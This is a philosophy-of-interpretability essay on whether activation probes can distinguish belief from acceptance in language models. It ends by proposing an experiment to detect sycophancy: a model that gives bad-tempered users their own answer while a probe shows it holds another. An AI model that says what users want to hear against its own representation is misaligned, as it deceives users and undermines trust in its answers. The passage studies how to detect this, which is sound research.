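Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think probes are the wrong tool for deciding whether models have beliefs. Their main worry is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. A couple might tell their caterer that it is going to rain, accepting this for planning even though they think it will probably stay dry. If we could probe the couple while they planned, we might find a state that represented rain, guided their decisions about tents and chairs, and fitted their other plans. That state would come close to meeting the four standards without being a belief.

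Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. If tents became very expensive, the couple might stop planning for rain, but they would still think rain just as likely. Friedman and Duede argue that we therefore have to observe a model in many settings, and that probes as researchers now use them are too crude to detect the difference.

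They compare looking inside a model to studying a bird's feather. Nobody would discover from a feather alone that birds fly, but someone who has watched birds fly can ask what the feather contributes. They think researchers should first study how a model's behavior changes with its instructions, the tools available and the earlier conversation, and only then look inside. They accept that work on activations may produce important results, but not that it could provide the largest part of the explanation.

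This is a fair criticism of most existing probes, which researchers train on lists of isolated sentences. The effect of adding "Is the following correct?" shows how much a small change of setting can matter. But Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use already requires an inner state to affect behaviour, and researchers can apply a probe in many settings. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this is a research task, which doesn't imply that it can't be done.

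Defenders can also point out that behaviour has the same difficulty. Ying and colleagues call it lying when the model switches to the user's answer. But the user may have changed the model's mind, since a doctorate in mathematics is a reason to trust someone about mathematics. The model prints the same letter whether it has changed its mind, is accepting his answer for the sake of the conversation, or is saying what he wants to hear.

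We could begin to separate these possibilities by varying users' expertise and temper independently. Some users would have doctorates and others would have failed the course, and some in each group would say that they hate being contradicted. A probe that had passed tests of use on similar questions would show, for each user, which answer the model was treating as true. If that answer changed with the user's expertise but not with temper, the model would be treating the user's opinion as evidence, as a believer should. If it changed with temper, acceptance would be the better description. If the model gave the bad-tempered users their own answer while the probe still indicated the original one, we would have good reason to say that the model was telling them something it didn't believe.
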